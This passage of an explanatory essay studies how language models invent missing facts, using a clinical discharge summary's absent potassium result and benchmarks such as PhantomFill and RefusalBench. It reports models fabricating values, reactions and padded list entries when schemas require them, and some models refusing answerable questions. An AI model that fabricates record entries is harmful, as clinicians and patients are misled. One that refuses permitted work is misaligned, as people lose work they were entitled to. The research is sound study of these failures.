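They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen item of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen item of the other. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The LLaMA probes reached 0.93 and 0.94, while the small model's entropy alone reached 0.54. The same probes, trained only on Wikipedia, scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on code, question-and-answer posts and proceedings of the European Parliament. Probes for Pythia, another family of models, did worse, with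 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

These results suggest that the small model's internal state reflects whether a word is the kind a better-informed model would know. They somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers left out the borderline words. When those words were included, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75%.

Ahdritz and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no training and no larger model, except to check the results. Suppose the small model's leading candidates for the next word are A, B and C. The test builds a prompt from the original text completed with A, a marker that separates documents, and the original text again without an ending. It measures how strongly the model favors one continuation, then repeats the process with B and C. The idea is that a model that lacks a fact will repeat the answer given in the first copy, whereas a model that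 treats several words as acceptable will continue to spread probability among them. For LLaMA 7B, the test gave an AUC of about 0.7, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for plain entropy, but it did not work on Pythia.

If potassium in similar patients has a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L, the entropy of the value on the potassium line, to one decimal place, is about 4.4 bits, as if some 20 values were equally likely. A larger model has no better information about this patient, so its entropy is also about 4.4 bits. The labeling rule therefore classes the uncertainty as aleatoric, and the choice between 4.1 and 3.9 gets the same label as the choice of what to write after "Vänern is". A probe that learned these labels perfectly would not flag the invented number.

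Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their aleatoric group is a catch-all that also contains facts neither model knows, so they recommend using a very good larger model. A larger model helps with facts about lakes, but not with the result of one blood test.

The test with repeated text might do better here. A model that reads the same summary twice, with "4.1" in the first copy, would probably write 4.1 in the second. If it copies any value suggested this way, that is a fair sign that it has no evidence of its own. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) built a detector on a similar principle in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. They put earlier answers into the prompt and measured how much the next answer shifted towards them. Neither group tried medical records, so we can only guess how such a test would behave on a chart.

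In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) recorded several measures of uncertainty at every token while five small models worked through school mathematics and logic problems. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct solutions. A classifier could predict from the shape of the uncertainty curves whether the final answer would be right, with an AUC of up to 0.81 on the mathematics problems and almost as high after only 300 tokens. On the logic problems, its predictions for two of the models were barely better than chance.

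A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so falling uncertainty can mean that the model is getting closer to the answer. On the potassium line, it could mean the opposite. A model might reason that the patient received potassium, that most such patients recover and that 4.1 is typical. It would become more certain at each step without learning anything about her blood.

### Comparing several answers

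Another approach ignores wording and looks at whether a model's answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask the model the same question several times and put two answers in one group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. They then calculate the entropy of the groups:

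semantic entropy = −Σ₉ p(g) log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the share of the probability that falls in group g. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, this separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated on the wording.

Suppose ten runs on the potassium line give six different values, with one appearing three times, two appearing twice each and three appearing once each. Each value forms its own group because 4.1 doesn't imply 3.9, so the semantic entropy is about 2.4 bits, which is a clear warning and an improvement on the probe.

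But the warning doesn't identify what is wrong. Ten runs on a line for advice to the patient might also produce six different meanings, all of them acceptable. The warning also depends on the runs being different. If assistant training has left the model with a favorite value, so that it writes 4.1 nine times out of ten, the semantic entropy falls below half a bit even though the model has no result. Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning breaks calibration makes this a practical concern.

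Uncertainty reveals even less when the missing value is filled with a stock phrase, such as "no masses found", which turned up in an audit of AI-written clinical notes. Ten runs might give "no masses found", "no palpable masses" and "no mass felt", which all mean the same, so the semantic entropy is zero. Next-word entropy is also low. If a model gives the phrase a probability of 97% and puts the rest on one alternative, the entropy is 0.19 bits, and Ahdritz and colleagues would never examine a place where the small model is so certain. The model has good reason to be certain, because most such notes do report no masses, but neither measure depends on whether a doctor examined the patient.

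Farquhar and colleagues say their method is for answers that vary arbitrarily and won't catch errors a model makes consistently. A consistent error in trivia usually means that the model learned something false, but in clinical notes a model can make one by recording normal findings simply because most patients are healthy.

### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for direct signs of missing knowledge inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, each active only some of the time. Some features responded to athletes, films, cities and songs the model could recall facts about, and others responded to names it couldn't. When the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names, the model declined to answer more often, and when they strengthened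 the one for known names, it made up facts about unknown people.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write.

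A model could easily make the same mistake with a chart. "Woman, 71" contains no name that could be unfamiliar to the model, and the rest of the summary uses familiar terms such as potassium, furosemide and vomiting. If the patient were a famous politician, the features for known names would probably activate strongly, but the model would have no more information about the blood sample.

### Checking whether the input contains the observation

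The detectors so far examine the model or its answers. For a record, the input needs checking, because an entry is legitimate only if the input contains the observation behind it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test for something close to this in *Sufficient Context*, a study of models that answer questions using retrieved documents. They call the documents sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definitive answer, which a judge can decide without knowing the right answer. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases.

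They also found that documents without the answer can make a model answer wrongly more often. Gemma, one of the smaller models they tested, gave wrong answers to 10% of questions with no documents and 66% with insufficient documents. The discharge summary is this kind of document, since it contains a lot of relevant text but no discharge potassium.

To decide when a model should answer, Joren and colleagues combined a judgment of whether the documents were sufficient with the model's confidence in its answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share it got right by 2–10%. They needed both signals because a model can often answer correctly from memory when the documents are insufficient, and a rule based only on sufficiency would discard those answers. That reason for using confidence doesn't apply to records. If the summary doesn't contain the discharge potassium, a confident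 model can't supply it any better than a hesitant one, so the check can ignore confidence.

When applied line by line, the check gives the right result in the cases where the other detectors fail. It lets the model copy the admission potassium but requires it to look up the discharge value before supplying it. The model can write "No masses found" only if the notes or the recording include an abdominal examination, regardless of the 97%.

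Such a check has to require support for what a document states, not just the absence of contradiction. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of reasoning over long medical records, in which an answer passes if the judges find it complete and free of any claim that contradicts the record. This rule would not catch "no masses found" when nobody examined the abdomen, because nothing in the record contradicts it. The company's legal test comes closer to requiring support, because it compares each finished document with the source files and gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

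*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) measures support differently, by deleting sentences from the input and calculating how much less probable a given statement becomes. If a model has copied a sodium of 138 from a laboratory printout, deleting the printout should make "138" far less probable. If the model has invented "no masses found", no deletion would change the phrase's probability much. But the same could be true when the doctor did examine the abdomen and said so, because the phrase is probable even without the doctor's statement. A judge that checks the input for a record of the examination doesn't have this problem.

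The summary contains a potassium value from admission, and a careless judge could accept it as support for the discharge line. A judge might also accept the potassium treatment as grounds for inferring a normal result, which would allow the model to guess. If the 93% accuracy held for a chart with 50 lines, the judge would get three or four wrong.

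## When to guess, when to hedge and when to leave a gap

Suppose a check finds no discharge potassium in the input, and the model cannot look it up. The model still has to write something in that field. A simple scoring rule shows when a guess is worth the risk, although it needs some adjustment for records.

### A threshold for answering

Give a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, so that L measures how bad an error is compared with how good a right answer is. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

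p − (1 − p)L

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better when p is greater than (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*. It is zero if errors carry no penalty, so the model should always guess, and it rises to 50% at L = 1, 90% at L = 9 and 95% at L = 19. Kalai and colleagues point out that rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a test gives 75% credit for "I don't know", a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure, the same threshold as if each error lost 3 points.

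They credit the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analyzed pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. For example, a machine that reads typed characters can pass a smudged one to a clerk. Under Chow's rule, the machine accepts its most likely reading only if that reading's probability is at least 1 − t, where t depends on the penalties for rejections and errors. With the scores above, t is 1/(1 + L), which gives the same threshold.

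Now suppose a better model gives 4.1, its likeliest value for the potassium line, a probability of 12% instead of 8%. The expected score for writing it is 0.12 − 0.88L. The model could also write just "normal", which we can suppose has a 90% chance of being right and so scores 0.90 − 0.10L. The numbers are illustrative:

| Completion | Chance of being right | L = 1 | L = 9 | L = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
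| "4.1 mmol/L" | 12% | −0.76 | −7.80 | −16.60 |
| "normal" | 90% | 0.80 | 0 | −1.00 |
| "[result not available]" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, writing the exact value is worse than leaving a gap. It would be worthwhile only if the harm from an error were less than about 14% of the benefit of a right answer. Whether to write "normal" instead of leaving a gap depends on L.

Nobody can determine L from the summary. Kalai and colleagues stress that it varies with the situation, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A single L also can't represent errors in both directions, because overstating the elevator's capacity is worse than understating it. Similarly, if the model writes "normal" for a patient whose potassium is low, she may go untreated, but if it writes "low" for a patient whose potassium is normal, she probably just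 gets an extra blood test.

An average score also hides which patients the errors affect. Suppose a model writes "normal" in 1,000 notes like this one, and 100 of the patients have abnormal potassium. The model is 90% accurate, but it misses every abnormal result, and those are the patients for whom the line matters most.

### What a reader learns from a guess

A doctor who reads "4.1 mmol/L" from the laboratory learns something about the patient. To see what the doctor learns from a guess, let V be the true value, C the context the model had and G the value it wrote. The model computes G from C, perhaps with some randomness in how the software picks tokens, and that randomness has nothing to do with the patient's blood. For a reader who already knows C, therefore,

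P(V | G, C) = P(V | C)

The probabilities for the true value are the same before and after reading the guess. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between V and G given C is zero:

I(V; G | C) = 0

Suppose the family doctor has read the rest of the summary and correctly puts the chance of an abnormal potassium at 10%. An invented value of 4.1 provides no evidence, so the chance is still 10% after the doctor reads it. But a doctor who mistakes the number for a laboratory result will put the chance close to zero and may cancel the repeat blood test.

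This argument assumes that readers have the general medical knowledge the model draws on and the time to think the case through, but they often don't. A model trained on many thousands of summaries may predict furosemide's effect on potassium better than a junior doctor, so its estimate could be informative. The model should present that estimate as knowledge about similar patients.

A single sampled number also conveys that knowledge poorly. If the standard deviation is again 0.5 mmol/L, an estimate at the center of the distribution typically misses the true value by about 0.5 mmol/L, while a random draw misses by about 0.7 mmol/L because both the draw and the patient's true value vary.

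The scoring rule can take this into account. It gives a right answer 1 point on the assumption that the reader gains something from it. If the reader could have inferred "normal" from the rest of the summary, a right guess is worth less. Call its value r. The threshold becomes

p > L / (r + L)

With r = 0.1 and L = 1, the threshold rises from 50% to 91%, so "normal" doesn't meet it even in the mildest column of the table. As r approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100%, which is why a 95% chance of normal heart sounds doesn't justify writing "normal" for a patient nobody examined. The reader could already have guessed that most hearts sound normal, and consulted the chart to find out about this patient's heart.

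### How statisticians fill in missing values

Statisticians invent values too, and for good reasons. In the 1970s, Donald Rubin proposed a method called *multiple imputation* for surveys in which some people leave questions blank. A program replaces each blank with a random draw from the values that the rest of the data make plausible. It does this several times, which produces several completed copies of the data set, and the analyst runs the same calculation on each copy. The final estimate is the average of the results, and its variance is

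T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where m is the number of copies, W is the average variance calculated within a copy, and B is the variance of the estimates from one copy to the next. The term with B carries the uncertainty about the missing values into the final result.

Suppose researchers want the average discharge potassium of 100 patients but have results for only 75. The standard deviation is 0.5, and nothing else in the data helps to predict potassium. If they fill the 25 blanks once and treat the invented values as measurements, they get a standard error (the typical error in the average) of 0.050. If they instead fill the blanks in many copies of the data and combine the results with Rubin's formula, they get 0.058, the same as from the 75 real results alone. The larger figure is correct because the invented values add no information here.

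Imputation is still useful, because real data sets have many columns. A patient with no potassium result may have a known age, diagnosis and kidney function, and researchers who dropped every patient with any blank would lose that information. The known columns can also help predict the missing one.

A language model that writes "4.1 mmol/L" does roughly what the imputation program does when it first fills in a blank. But nobody labels the number as a draw, makes further draws or widens the margin of error. Imputation is also meant for studying groups, and no doctor should decide one patient's treatment from an imputed potassium value. If researchers later pool the charts, they can't apply Rubin's method because they can't tell which values were missing.

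The reason a value is missing can also be informative. Standard multiple imputation assumes that, given the rest of the data, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. That may not hold in a hospital, where a clinician may have skipped a test because the patient looked well, or the laboratory may have phoned through an alarming result that nobody typed in. A marked gap prompts somebody to find out why the value is missing.

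### Where each completion works best

A guess works well when the reader knows that nobody observed the value. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for invented government statistics for a satire (OpenAI, 2025). The model should supply them, because the user has no reasonable expectation that they are true. Similarly, a software tester who needs 500 fake discharge summaries wants a number on most potassium lines, including some dangerous values, to see whether the software reacts to them.

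Forecasts are similar. Anyone who asks for a patient's potassium level next week knows that the laboratory hasn't measured it, and can compare the forecast with the result later. A researcher testing how well a base model predicts hospital text wants the model's actual distribution over numbers, not a gap on every line.

Hedges are best when the reader has to make a decision and an estimate would help. Suppose the family doctor is deciding whether to bring the repeat blood test forward and can't reach the hospital. "No result seen; from the treatment, about a 10% chance that it is abnormal" is more useful than a gap, because the doctor can weigh the 10% against factors the model has no information about, such as how hard it is for this patient to get to the clinic. If the model writes "normal" or leaves a gap, it has in effect chosen L for the doctor.

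Scores of 1, 0 and −L leave no room for hedges. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are deliberately simple, and they would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess". OpenAI's 2025 Spec has five outcomes, ranked from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

To decide when to hedge, we need to attach numbers to the ranking. For a case with high stakes, we might choose 1 for a correct flat statement, 0.5 for a correct hedge, 0 for a gap, −1 for a wrong hedge and −19 for a wrong flat statement. If p is the probability that a guess is right, a hedge beats a gap when 0.5p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above two thirds. A flat statement beats a hedge only when p is above about 97%. At 90%, "probably normal" scores 0.5 × 0.90 − 0.10, or 0.35, compared with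 0 for the gap and −1 for a flat "normal". The exact value has only a 12% chance of being right, so it is not worth giving, even with a hedge.

These scores favor a hedge in a conversation with the doctor. In the discharge summary, a marked gap is usually better, because people and software will copy the line into other documents, where the next reader may not see the word "probably". If the estimate is worth keeping, the model can put it in a separate note to the clinician or in a part of the summary that is clearly for assessments.

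### What hedges and gaps cost

If somebody shortens "probably normal" to "normal" when copying it into a referral letter, the entry scores −1 instead of 0.35 under the scoring above. If this happens to a share q of hedges, their average score is 0.35(1 − q) − q, which falls below zero once q exceeds about 26%. A hospital that wanted to allow hedges in its records would need to find out how often its staff and software drop them.

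A hedge can also fail when it stays in the document, because some readers ignore it. Kalai and colleagues say that in many applications, withholding a low-confidence answer may be better than showing it, particularly to users who disregard warnings. Leaving a gap prevents these readers from acting on a guess.

A gap may survive into the final document, and a patient who receives a letter containing "[result not available]" may reasonably think the hospital was careless. But the patient's doctor can see the gap and phone the laboratory, whereas an invented number looks like a real result. Software can also search a draft for square brackets before the clinician signs it, but not for plausible invented numbers.

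Gaps also annoy people who asked for a finished document and got one with work left to do. The scoring rule accounts for this by subtracting the annoyance from the gap's score of zero. At L = 19, a flat "normal" scores −1, so annoyance would have to subtract a full point, as much as a right answer earns, before the guess was equally good. At L = 1, "normal" already scored higher than a gap. Annoyance is therefore a good reason to guess at trivial details but a weak reason to guess at laboratory results.

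The objection to leaving gaps is stronger when there are many of them. A clinician who finds 30 in a two-page draft may start deleting them, including the important one, without checking any. The model should therefore look up whatever it can before it marks anything, and it can leave out minor details that nobody expects to find. OpenAI's 2025 advice was to omit an uncertain detail if it isn't essential to the response. That works for a remark about the patient's appetite, but if the model deleted the whole potassium line, the family doctor might never notice that a result was missing.

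The wording of a gap also matters. A model that writes "[Not measured]" is still making up a fact about what happened in the hospital, and the statement would be false if the result is in the laboratory's system. "[No result in the documents provided]" is safer because the model can check it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since the 2025 version. An August 2026 update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI has also reorganized the guidance around five values, according to its announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

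One of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that writes "4.1 mmol/L" in a real chart violates this value, because it implies that it knows of a measurement when it does not. Another value is care, which includes doing work that people can rely on.

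The October update also changed some defaults and removed much of the detailed style guidance, so the 2025 rules show how OpenAI has applied its principles but may not be the current wording. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He was judging the document as a whole, so individual rules may still have changed.

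Several of the 2025 examples resemble the potassium line. In one, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the pill's name. OpenAI marked "It looks like ibuprofen" as a violation, although ibuprofen is common and the guess might well be right.

Another example is MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings that a program computes from text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may give it from memory. It is unlikely to have memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even with "I believe", but OpenAI considered omitting the hedge worse.

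For uncertain numbers, OpenAI recommended round figures or ranges. A model asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age could answer "over 100" or "100-150", but not 127. OpenAI also told models to use natural phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless asked. Natural phrases may suit a conversation, but a developer building software for clinicians would benefit from asking for percentages and intervals.

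The 2025 Spec also warns against placeholders. When a user asks for help with a Valentine's card for a husband, OpenAI wanted the model to ask about him, and it marked a generic card addressed to "[Husband's Name]" as a violation. The user is there to answer questions, and a card without personal details has little point. A discharge summary, by contrast, is still mostly useful without the last potassium result, which the clinician may have to look up. So the example is a reason not to use a placeholder when the model could ask an easy question, but it doesn't imply that a model should invent the husband's name.

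By default, the 2025 rule against lying protected third parties as well as the user and the developer. This matters for records because the person misled is often someone other than the person who asked. For example, a clinician who knows that the software filled in the potassium line may send the summary to a family doctor who doesn't know.

Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution. In the January 2026 version, it asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and honest about what it did and didn't do. These norms apply to sincere assertions, so a story or role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. A line in a real chart is a sincere assertion by this standard, because the chart's readers haven't agreed to read fiction.

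Published rules describe what a company is aiming for, and its models don't always follow them. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates cover all kinds of behavior, so compliance with the rules on missing values could be much higher or lower.

### When the user says only "complete this"

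Suppose a user pastes in the discharge summary and types only "complete this". The user may be a clinician finishing a real chart, a lecturer preparing a class or a tester who needs sample data. Kalai and colleagues note that people rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts, and this user hasn't even said whether the patient is real.

The context often contains clues about whether a record is real. A hospital number and a folder of scanned letters suggest a real patient, while a request for 20 variations suggests test data. The October 2026 Spec has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on using earlier conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people want.

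If there are no clues, the model can compare the two possible mistakes. If it leaves a gap for the lecturer, the lecturer has to send one more message. If it invents a number for the clinician, a false result may enter a chart unnoticed. If the second mistake is 50 times as bad as the first, and P is the probability that the record is real, leaving a gap is better when 50P > 1 − P, or when P is above about 2%. Even if the second mistake were only 10 times as bad, a gap would be better when P is above about 9%.

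A clinician who asks a model to complete a summary probably doesn't mean that it may invent missing facts, even though a summary with a gap in it isn't complete. If a doctor asked a nurse to complete a chart, the nurse would look for the potassium result and, if it wasn't there, say so rather than make one up.

The model can also serve both kinds of user by writing "[no result in the text provided]" on the potassium line and adding, outside the document, that it can supply a realistic value if the case is made up. This fits OpenAI's 2025 advice to start the work while asking questions, when feasible.

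The offer only works if somebody reads it. OpenAI told models to ask clarifying questions only in conversations. When their output goes straight into other software, models were told to return exactly what the request specified, even if the request was somewhat ambiguous. In that setting, the model can only mark the gap.

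## How instructions and output formats change the answer

A model can mark a missing fact only if the output format allows it. When the output goes to other software, developers usually specify a *schema*, a fixed format with named fields, some of them required. If the schema requires a number for the discharge potassium, "[result not available]" counts as an error. Templates for hospital notes and police reports can cause a similar problem.

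### The same question in prose and in a form

*PhantomFill* measures how much the format matters. It asks 13 models the same question about the same input and changes only the form of the answer. In the main test, the input is a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, for example, but without the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people reacted, so any specific description is a fabrication. It answers in one of three formats:

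- two to four sentences of prose
- a schema in which every field accepts an *escape value*, an entry such as "insufficient_evidence" or null that says the evidence is missing
- a schema with no escape values, which requires a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation

A program scores the two schema versions by checking whether the fields contain concrete values. A language model judges the prose, and a second judge from another model family agreed with it 93% of the time. The table shows how often the models fabricated a reaction, in most cases out of 40 answers per format.

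| Model | Prose | Escape values | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused all 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |

When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it pointed out in 39 of its 40 answers that it had no replies to go on. When the format had required fields, it made up a reaction every time, such as "mixed" opinion, and listed themes from replies it had never seen. The model could clearly detect that the replies were missing, so more knowledge would not have helped.

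Only GPT-5.5 shows such a large jump. Most of the open models already made up reactions in more than 80% of their prose answers, so the required fields could not raise the rate much. A developer who tested these models only in prose would correctly conclude that most of them were unreliable, but would greatly underestimate how often GPT-5.5 makes up reactions when fields are required.

The three Claude models handled the required schema differently, and the differences didn't follow model size. Haiku, the smallest, refused to fill it in and explained why in prose. Sonnet usually filled it in, and Opus usually refused. *PhantomFill* plausibly attributes the differences to training, but the test can't show what in the training caused them.

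Whether a model fabricates also depends on the subject. A second test gave models a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed, with a schema that asked for the customer's mood, main complaints and a word-for-word quotation. None of the Claude models, including Sonnet, fabricated anything, perhaps because inventing a particular customer's words is more obviously wrong than summing up a crowd. When the ticket included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals did depend on the missing evidence. *PhantomFill* did not test medical records, and Sonnet's results suggest that a developer would have to test them separately.

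### Fields with no room for a disclaimer

How often GPT-5.5 made things up varied widely between fields of the support ticket. It chose a mood for the customer, such as "frustrated", in all 20 trials, although it had only information such as the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts. It never made up a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that field. It made up complaints in 3 of 20 trials.

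A model can write a disclaimer in a text field, but it can't choose one from a fixed list of moods unless the designer included it. It also can't write "no result seen" in a potassium field that accepts only numbers.

When a schema sets a minimum list length, models can fill the list with wrong items even if the document contains some correct ones. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open models 558 real documents, such as emails and case reports, and asked them to list the requests, medications or other items in each. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. The model listed the request, another sentence from the email and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

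Stating a minimum number of items in the schema raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4% when documents had fewer items than that minimum. Most of the extra entries were text from the document, so about half of them would pass a check that each entry appears in the document.

Refusing to fill in a schema avoids fabrication but breaks the software. A program that expects JSON, a common format for structured data, can't read Haiku's paragraph of explanation, so a refusal looks the same as a system failure. On the posts without replies, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both fabrication and broken output. On the support tickets, Opus partly solved the problem by returning valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. This doesn't fit the schema, but a program can still read it and report what is missing.

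Many developers handle broken output by having the software return the error message to the model for another attempt. Barali and Paudel tried this once on every list that fell short of the minimum. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the share of these lists with too many entries rose from 10% to 69%. They did not test refusals, but a hospital system that repeatedly prompts a model for a valid potassium value could well get an invented one.

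### Escape values that models leave unused

Adding an escape value to each field stopped GPT-5.5 from fabricating and almost always stopped Opus, but the nine open models still fabricated in 60% to 100% of their answers. One of them, Gemma 4 e4B, fabricated more often with escape values (92%) than in prose (65%).

In these tests, the prompt described the schema, but the model could still write something else. *PhantomFill* also tested five open models with *enforced decoding*, in which the software blocks every token that would break the schema. The schema allowed "insufficient_evidence" or null as entries. In 203 trials, the models never used either value for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. They used one 12 times for how controversial the post was, after they had already described a reaction in the other fields.

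*PhantomFill* takes this as a sign that the models use the escape value only where doing so has no downside. The counts fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. Escape values, like gaps in discharge summaries, may be rare in the training data, in which case software that always picks the most probable entry might never write one.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found a related problem with fixed lists. Three small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten software tools for a request, or "None" if no tool was suitable. The prompt explained the "None" option in every condition. Restricting the output to the list helped the models pick the right tool when there was one. When no tool was suitable, the restriction lowered the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and did not reliably raise it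 in any of the six.

Barali and Paudel got better results from an escape value. Their prompt told the models to write "N/A" if the information was not available, and the enforced schema allowed it. On documents with too few items, this reduced the share of padded lists from 90% to 51%. When documents had no items but at least one was required, the share of outputs with an unsupported entry fell from 82% to 30%, slightly below the 35% with no minimum. The explicit instruction may have helped, but the models and the task also differed from those in *PhantomFill*.

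A model can use an escape value often without using it at the right times. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". They asked each question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. With the correct answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Replacing the correct answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 points for the two models that changed most, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

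Some of Astra's abstentions were probably sensible, since the models had to answer difficult questions without the research papers. A missing potassium result should be easier to detect, because the model only has to check the documents it was given. A developer should still test a schema both with and without the result in the input. If the model answers "not available" about as often in both cases, a high rate is little evidence that it detects missing results.

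### What a short instruction can do

Instructions can be very effective when the model answers in prose. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this with three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. In one scenario, a visa applicant asks whether they have to pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family. One version of the material states that the applicant must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what that entitlement is. A model might easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

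Mohammadi tested 30 cases, made up of five scenarios with six versions of the reference material each. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times. At first, Mohammadi told the models only that they were advisory assistants and that this was their reference material. Mohammadi then added "Answer only from the reference material above" and told them to say when the material didn't cover part of the question.

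| | Haiku, before | Haiku, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims on parts not covered | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Unsupported additions to parts covered | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| No answer on parts covered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Much of the gap-filling therefore happened because the models had no instructions on how to use the material. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which left out some answers that the material contained.

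The main remaining fault was overstating the source. Given material stating that "most programmes require 6.5" in an English test, a model answered that the score needed was 6.5. Given material stating that many job sites prohibit bots, a model answered a question about using them with an unqualified "No". A model could make the same mistake in a medical record by writing "potassium normal" when a nurse had noted only that the patient "thinks her last potassium was fine".

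This fault is also hard to measure. With Haiku as the judge, as in the table, the rate of unsupported additions after the instruction was 2% for Haiku and 8% for Llama. When Mohammadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same answers, the rates were 17% and 19%. The choice of judge also affected the share of parts the models dealt with correctly before the instruction. It was 54% for Haiku and 44% for Llama with Haiku as the judge, but 30% and 32% with Sonnet, too close to tell the models apart. The main result held with Sonnet as the judge, with unsupported claims on uncovered parts at 2% for Haiku and 9% for Llama after the instruction.

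Mohammadi also tried RAGAS, a standard measure of how well the source supports an answer. RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, because nothing in the source supports it. A hospital that used this measure to choose its software would penalize software that marks missing information.

*PhantomFill* also tested instructing models not to infer sentiment and to say if there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction reduced fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. When the output had required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5, which fabricated in every trial with and without it. Opus mostly refused either way. Only Phi-4 changed completely, going from 100% fabrication to 0% by writing null in every field.

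Each model had only ten trials, but ten fabrications out of ten would be unlikely if the true rate were much below 70%. The contrast with Mohammadi's results makes sense, because a model can't follow an instruction to say what is missing if the schema has no place to say it. A prompt that was well tested in a chat window may therefore fail to prevent fabrication when a developer uses it to fill in a form.

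### Missing outcomes and reasoning models

The discharge summary describes a whole hospital stay but leaves out the result. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar test. It starts with questions that a text answers, then edits the text or the question so that no reliable answer is possible. One of its 176 kinds of edit removes the outcome from a description of a trial or an experiment. In the paper's example, the only information in the text is that the jury deliberated for two days, and the question is what the ruling was.

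The prompt told models to answer only from the text or else reply with a code for what was wrong, such as missing information or a contradiction. The models identified missing information most easily. That is encouraging for the potassium line, but they also used this code as a catch-all for other problems, so the result looks better than it is.

Across all the problems, the best model chose the right code 73% of the time with one document and 47% with several. A hospital would care more about whether the model left the number out than about which code it chose. By that standard, GPT-4o did well with one document, failing to refuse in only about 4% of the cases where it should have. But it also refused to answer more than 60% of the questions whose answers were in the text, so in a chart it might leave out results that the laboratory had reported.

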